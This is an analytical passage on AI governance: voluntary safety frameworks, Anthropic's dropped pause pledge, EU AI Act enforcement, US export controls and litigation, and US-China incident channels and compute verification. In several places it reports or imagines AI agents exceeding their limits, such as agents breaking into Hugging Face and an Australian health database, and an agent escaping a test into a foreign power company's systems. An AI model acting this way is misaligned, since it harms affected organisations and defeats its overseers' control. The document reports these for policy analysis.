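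The Seoul commitments of May 2024 offer a slightly better test, because the 16 companies had a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

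Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot explain those. The other nine came afterwards, most in the weeks around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the promise prompted companies to write them.

The 12 frameworks are fairly weak, however. Researchers scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied every leading practice from the others would have scored only 54%. Many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or judge whether it had kept its word.

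### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The most demanding promise an AI developer can make is to stop development. From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model approached a level before the safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

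Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This corresponds to the payoff of 0 that a developer gets for slowing alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive, speaking to *TIME*, questioned the point of unilateral promises when "competitors are blazing ahead".

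Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone.

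Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. They also point out that the promise had always been conditional, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

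Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does seem to have changed the company's behaviour while the burden was moderate. It led Anthropic to put stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in place in May 2025, and Anthropic kept them in version 3.0. But the company gave up the part of the policy that might have made it lose its position before that part was ever tested. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any laboratory worthless. The latter view goes too far, because the policy did lead to those protections.

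The new policy contains promises that depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has done so. A developer in a stag hunt would behave this way, but Aumann's argument implies that one in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promises and then find the evidence about its rivals insufficient.

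Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, although no promise required it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay is ruinous.

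Anthropic will voluntarily try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. This delay is still short, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much further a developer may be willing to go if its rivals have to do the same.

### What talks can do without sanctions

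Sharing information is probably the most dependable use of talks, because each side can benefit even if neither trusts the other. The Vienna Convention is a good precedent. The practice is less developed among AI companies, as their record on the White House promises suggests. A company that discovers a new way for models to escape their test environments has reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits. Participants in talks can weaken these reasons by agreeing in advance what a company should report and who will see it.

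There is some evidence that talks set expectations, including the effect of signing treaties and the rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Amodei (2026) describes how this can work between companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it is plausible in an industry where companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

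Expectations alone often achieve little when a rule conflicts with what a government wants. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, partly to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* describes interviews in four high-income countries four years later, in which most people reported no significant change in policy because of the code. Others interviewed eleven months after its adoption had said much the same. Rich countries still needed nurses, and the code did not make hiring them from abroad more expensive.

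Shaming a company or government that breaks its word requires a clear promise and a visible breach, as in the CFC-11 case. The White House promises were often too vague for anyone to say exactly when a company had failed, since companies committed "generally" to things like advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of success, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps after six months. This would make shaming easier, but Hoffman's team found no benefit from transparency procedures in treaties, so it would be unwise to expect much from publicity alone, especially against a government that controls its own press.

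Anthropic is a partial test of whether public goals change behaviour without penalties. It replaced some of its commitments with targets and publicly grades its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met one target, an automated method for finding ways round its safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose both the target and the test for meeting it, and better safeguards also help it sell its models.

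There is better evidence that voluntary promises help bring about laws. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Williams and Freund trace these rules to the companies' own policies. Legislators could see from those policies that such a framework was possible and roughly what it should contain. Companies that had already written one also had less reason to oppose the requirement. In May 2024, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said formal regulation would have to back them up.

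Promises can also take the place of law, as Nemitz feared when he wrote about ethics codes. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, including independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The accord may give Washington a reason not to follow California in turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty.

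## Whether courts and regulators can constrain the strongest actors

Supporters of binding law expect courts and regulators to constrain the strongest actors when promises don't. Since 2024 there have been enough cases against some of the largest technology companies and the US government to test this. Both have lost in court, though the rulings often came late or went only partly against them, and some of the most important decisions about AI never reached a judge.

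### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the Union to document how they built them, help firms that build on them, summarise the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the riskiest models must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies whose models were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

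For the first year, nobody could enforce these duties. The European Commission's AI Office gained that power on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

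The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $12 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had a turnover of about $400 billion in 2025. That might not deter a company that expected to gain more by launching early. If the AI Office caught half of all breaches and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be 1.5% of turnover, so a company that could make extra profit equal to 2% of turnover by breaking the rules would still gain on average. The power to remove a model from the EU market is probably the stronger threat, at least for companies that sell a lot there.

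The AI Office has started slowly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model makers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models carry the largest risks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. A company that answers misleadingly can now be fined, but a request for information is only an early step in enforcement.

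The office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, far fewer than Anthropic alone recently moved to safety work. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. The rules also have a gap, because it is not certain that the duty to report incidents covered models OpenAI was still testing.

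Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed more time for the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under amendments made in 2026, these rules will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. National governments will enforce most of these rules, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had reportedly told the Commission which authority to contact. The delay therefore mostly affects people who depend on an employer, a bank or a government agency, and leaves the duties of the largest model makers in place.

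It is too early to say whether the AI Act will constrain the strongest AI companies. We will know more if the Commission fines an American developer or withdraws its model from the EU market over Washington's objections. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with that law, from entering the country. The Commission was willing to impose the fine, but its officials now know that enforcing European law can bring US penalties against them personally.

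### Google's search monopoly

American competition law has been tested more fully. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021.

The government wanted Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. He refused both in his remedies decision of September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' searches with qualified competitors. Alphabet's shares rose about 9% the next day, which suggests that investors had feared a harsher ruling.

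AI affected the decision in two ways. Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini assistant, so that Google could not use such contracts to dominate the next way of finding information. AI companies that compete with Google in search may also qualify for the shared data. But he treated AI as a reason for restraint too, because companies such as OpenAI had the money and technology to challenge Google in a way that no search engine had for years. In effect, he relied on competition rather than a break-up to constrain Google.

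It was a reasonable bet, since ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. But the companies that could challenge Google are also very large, and Google's share of AI compute gives it an advantage over most of them. In January 2026, Apple agreed to build new versions of its AI models on Gemini. Mehta's judgment allows the deal as long as it is not exclusive, so Google can still reach Apple's customers.

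Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The states want the court to ban payments for default status. Without a ban, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than six years after the lawsuit began and four years after the release of ChatGPT.

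American courts have been willing to rule that Google broke the law and to regulate how it behaves, but not to make it smaller. In a separate case about advertising technology, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its systems but refused to break up the business. Another judge had already rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. This leaves the two federal competition agencies "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

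### Washington's control over model releases

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order called this a voluntary framework and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully impose such a requirement without statutory authority, and predicted that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so.

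Ten days later the Commerce Department used a statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which ones were foreign. Both models became available again on 1 July.

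On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The government approved a wider launch in July. Timothy Lee concluded from this that Washington was making policy for the whole industry and had not singled out Anthropic (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026)).

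Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that although no single step created a licensing system, the steps together amount to one because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary system of licensing or approval.

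The argument seems right about how the system works. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will do almost anything to avoid losing it for several weeks, so a request from a government that has just withdrawn a rival's product has much the same effect as an order. But what happened to two companies in one summer is weak evidence of a settled system, and the government may have had good reasons. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos, which was unusually good at finding ways to break into software, may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this system arbitrary.

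The stronger complaint is that the administration exercises its power through a voluntary framework that it reportedly finished in early August but did not publish. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a company that joined could share its models with foreign governments. A developer cannot follow a rule it has not seen, so the framework fails Fuller's test that rules should be public, at least for anyone outside the arrangement.

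Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagines the administration deciding that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" entitled to an advanced model before an election, and that the Democratic National Committee is not. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it, and the excluded party might never learn of the decision.

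The courts offer less protection than Just Security predicted. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the law that normally lets companies challenge an agency's actions in court as arbitrary. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but that is harder to prove and may take months. The Commerce Department can also impose a control on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022 and 2025. OpenAI had no order to challenge because it had agreed to the government's request.

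### Anthropic against the administration

Anthropic's other dispute with the government did reach the courts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic had relaxed its terms for them but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude.

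Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without its restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

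Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two procurement laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. They had argued that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude once the military was using it, but by the time of the ruling they had conceded that Anthropic could not. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin wrote that national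 security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. But she stressed that the department could still choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. An officer who plans an operation around Claude needs to know that it will work. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to ban a contractor from using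 Claude in work unrelated to the military.

A month later the government won the second case, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law. That law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might have no way to interfere with the version the military already had, but it would train the next version, and the department would need to update to it.

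On the majority's reasoning, any AI developer could be a supply chain risk, because they all train new versions of their models. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to accept a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

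On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

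Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. If Anthropic wins, a company's contract will remain one of the few limits on such surveillance, and if the government wins, the only limits will be those in existing law. Nemitz would say that a legislature should decide a question this important to fundamental rights, but Congress has not.

The government's measures differ a good deal in how far they are public, general and open to challenge.

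| Measure | Public? | General? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early access, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Hardly, because it is formally voluntary |
| Export controls on two Claude models | Known, but without published rules on when models need a licence | No, one company | Partly, because ordinary review does not apply |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Only because OpenAI disclosed it | No, one company | Hardly, because OpenAI agreed |
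| Framework of August 2026 | No | Unknown | Hardly, while it is secret |
| Supply chain labels | Yes | No, one company | Yes, and Anthropic has won one case and lost the other so far |

Anthropic could fight the labels because they were the most formal of these measures. An administration that wants to avoid judges therefore has a reason to prefer private requests. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a system in which the Trump administration intervenes in individual companies without spelling out its rules.

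Congress could replace this system with public rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. Any bill that does not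 pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. All three would leave the power to block models with the executive branch, so their safeguards against misuse of that power matter as much as their safety rules. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule it.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

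Courts can constrain powerful actors only if they can keep working when those actors object. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, found this difficult in 2025. In November 2024 its judges had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. The United States, which is not a member and denies that the court has authority over Israelis, responded in February 2025 by sanctioning the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of the year it had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors.

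American sanctions bar American companies from providing services to the people they name. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. But Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

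The accounts can be reconciled, because Microsoft went on serving the court as an institution while Khan lost his email account. It remains unclear who decided to cut him off, and Microsoft may have left the decision to the court. This matters less for the court's independence than it might seem, because Microsoft would have been at risk under American law if Khan had kept the account. The court's ability to give its own prosecutor a normal email address therefore depended on how an American company interpreted an American president's order.

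In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company that the German government owns. The court can run these programs on its own machines, so no foreign supplier can easily switch them off. It cannot replace banks and payment cards in the same way. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under sanctions, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a French hotel.

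The court's judges kept applying the law despite the sanctions. In July 2025, six weeks after the United States sanctioned four of their colleagues, they refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. That same month, a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from enforcing the sanctions against two American human rights advocates who worked with the prosecutor, because doing so would probably violate their freedom of speech. But the judges in The Hague and most of the people whose cases they hear have no such right under American law.

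The case had little to do with AI, but a court that used a foreign AI model to translate testimony or search evidence would be even more vulnerable. Email is fairly easy to replace, but a model that has worked through millions of documents might not be, and losing it mid-trial could cause months of delay. Regulators face a similar problem if they use a company's model to help investigate that company.

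### Where law held and where it did not

An actor's strength does not explain these outcomes very well. Google is one of the richest companies in history and lost a case it badly wanted to win. The US government lost to Anthropic on a matter of national security, where courts usually defer to it. Supporters of binding law can fairly say that both results refute the claim that law never constrains the strongest actors.

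The two Anthropic cases are the closest thing to an experiment, since they involve the same company, the same secretary and much the same facts. One important difference was the wording of the law. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute but held that the 2018 law covered more. Judges have little to enforce when a law gives an official broad discretion. The cases also had different judges. A Democratic president appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court's majority, although Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

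Courts can also act only if someone is willing and able to sue. Anthropic had excellent lawyers and could still sell its shares to the public while the Pentagon excluded it. A small contractor with one large military customer would probably have accepted the term. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate over GPT-5.6, because winning a lawsuit in 2027 would have been worth much less than launching the model in July. When companies and officials settle privately, courts have nothing to rule on, and the public may not learn what either side gave up.

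A judge can lift a ban or order payment years later, but cannot restore the growth that Google's rivals might have had in the meantime. Courts therefore seem better suited to stopping a particular act, such as a boycott of one company, than to undoing an existing concentration of power. Dealing with concentrated power requires a regulator to act early. The AI Office now has the power to do so, but perhaps not the staff.

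Every clear success came from a court whose rulings bound the losing side at home. The ICC had valid warrants but no such authority over the United States, and the Framework Convention will not give any court such authority, even once it is in force. The EU is a partial exception because it can regulate American companies that sell in its market. Most of the world's people therefore rely on other countries' judges. When US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, customers in Nairobi had no obvious court to complain to.

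## Whether rival states could agree on limits and check them

No court or regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Both governments would therefore have to accept any limit on their frontier models, and each would need to be able to see that the other was keeping to it. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their officials had held only one earlier round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

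### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own account on 26 September. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list of eight outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both promise the incident channel. The Chinese list devotes three sentences to AI.

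The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not use the term. The wording is probably harmless, but "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. If an ordinary AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, an official who wanted to stay silent could argue that this was not an "SI incident".

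Neither the United States nor China has defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), but each state would have to judge for itself which incidents qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. They also have not published a deadline for sending or answering an alert.

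These gaps would matter if an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into the computers of a Chinese power company. The American company would have to notice and tell Washington, though no federal law on frontier AI requires it to. An American official would have to decide that the event was serious enough to report. Then a Chinese official would have to be on duty, believe the message, and know whether to disconnect the machines or wait. All this might have to happen within minutes. By comparison, OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health database in June 2026, and the prime minister did not disclose it until late September. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

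Trump has been fairly open about wanting little from the talks. On the morning of the summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Five days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (Alper and Rozen, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, 2026). His position is consistent with an incident channel, since two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing to any limits.

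### What happened in November

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks in Shenzhen to cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct line for alerts. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies.

Whether the promised round took place depends on what the two governments had promised, and reports differ. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to be the leaders' meeting, which did take place. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that an AI-specific dialogue was due in November. There is no public sign that a separate session was held or that the channel has opened, though officials may have met privately.

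The most substantial result concerns war. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The commitment he described is much broader than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is one official's description in a television interview, and neither government seems to have published an agreed text. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, which is a request and not yet an agreement.

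Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, which overstates what Trump said. Three days before the two leaders met, Trump's administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

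### What the Cold War hotline did and did not do

Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The real hotline used teleprinters, because written messages give leaders time to think and translators time to get the words right. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. From 30 August 1963, the hotline let each side send text directly in its own language.

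The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would likewise let one state explain an alarming event before the other had to guess what it meant.

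But the hotline did not settle disputes or limit weapons. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, Kosygin used it to threaten action, including military action, if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson responded by moving warships closer. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

The hotline did not make either side admit its accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told nobody abroad until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. An escaped AI agent would be easier to hide because it emits no radiation for other countries to detect. A hotline also doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. The memorandum on crisis communication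 that the two militaries promised in September is meant to help with this.

The vague start of the US-China channel on AI is not a reason to dismiss it, since the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents each had to report immediately. But the 1963 memorandum that set up their hotline had an annex specifying the cable's route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The United States and China have published nothing comparable for their AI channel.

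### Calls to pace the frontier

A more ambitious proposal came in September 2026, when Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", which means slowing development until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Three other heads of AI companies, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported the idea but did not help work out the details, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

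"Slower" could mean at least four things. Companies could train less often, train smaller models, wait before using a new model to build the next, or wait before releasing it to the public. Delaying a model's release would do little to slow AI research if the company kept using the model internally. Somebody would also have to decide when oversight had caught up, and by what test. By late November Amodei had become more specific, proposing a legally required wait before a model helps to build its successor.

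The slogan also leaves out how to bring in Chinese developers. Musk, Altman and Amodei run American companies, and Hassabis runs part of one. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission even for an agreement among American companies. Tony Oweke, who helped create the UN's Scientific Panel while advising Kenya's mission, complained to Stokel-Walker that technology companies keep asking governments to work together on AI safety but have failed to take part meaningfully in the UN's discussions.

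American voters might accept a slowdown. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good. Alper and Rozen reported that US House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China". That objection would be much weaker if Americans could see that Chinese developers had slowed down too. Likewise, in the game of slowing and racing, the threat to resume racing deters a rival from cheating only if each side can see what the other does.

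### How one state could check another

Verification can miss some breaches, as long as it is likely to expose a large one before the cheating state gains much from it. For limits on training, it would probably have four parts.

Each state could declare its data centres above some size, and its rival could check the list against satellite photographs, power lines and purchases of cooling equipment. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips is hard to hide because it draws roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site with 10,000 chips draws a tenth of that and looks like any other commercial data centre. Photographs also cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

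A list of buildings is more useful if it includes the number of chips in each. Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip's serial number as it left the factory and later check that the chip was where its owner said it was. China would have to let foreign inspectors into Huawei's suppliers, and the United States and Taiwan would have to let them into Nvidia's.

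Chips already sold are harder to account for. The world has about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a count that was 99% accurate would still miss 171,000, more than enough to train a frontier model if someone gathered them in one place. Smuggling makes the starting count less certain, because Washington doesn't know how many chips have been smuggled into China, and Beijing may not know either.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of the declared sites. If a state declared 200 data centres and broke the rules in two, inspectors who visited 20 would have about a 19% chance of reaching at least one of them. They would have to visit 59 to have an even chance. Cameras and seals left behind after a visit would improve these odds.

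Once inside, inspectors need to find out what the chips have been used for without learning the developer's secrets. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but changes if the model does. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could later choose a short stretch of the run, repeat it on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matched the saved fingerprints. A developer that had trained longer than it admitted would have fingerprints that didn't match any run it had declared.

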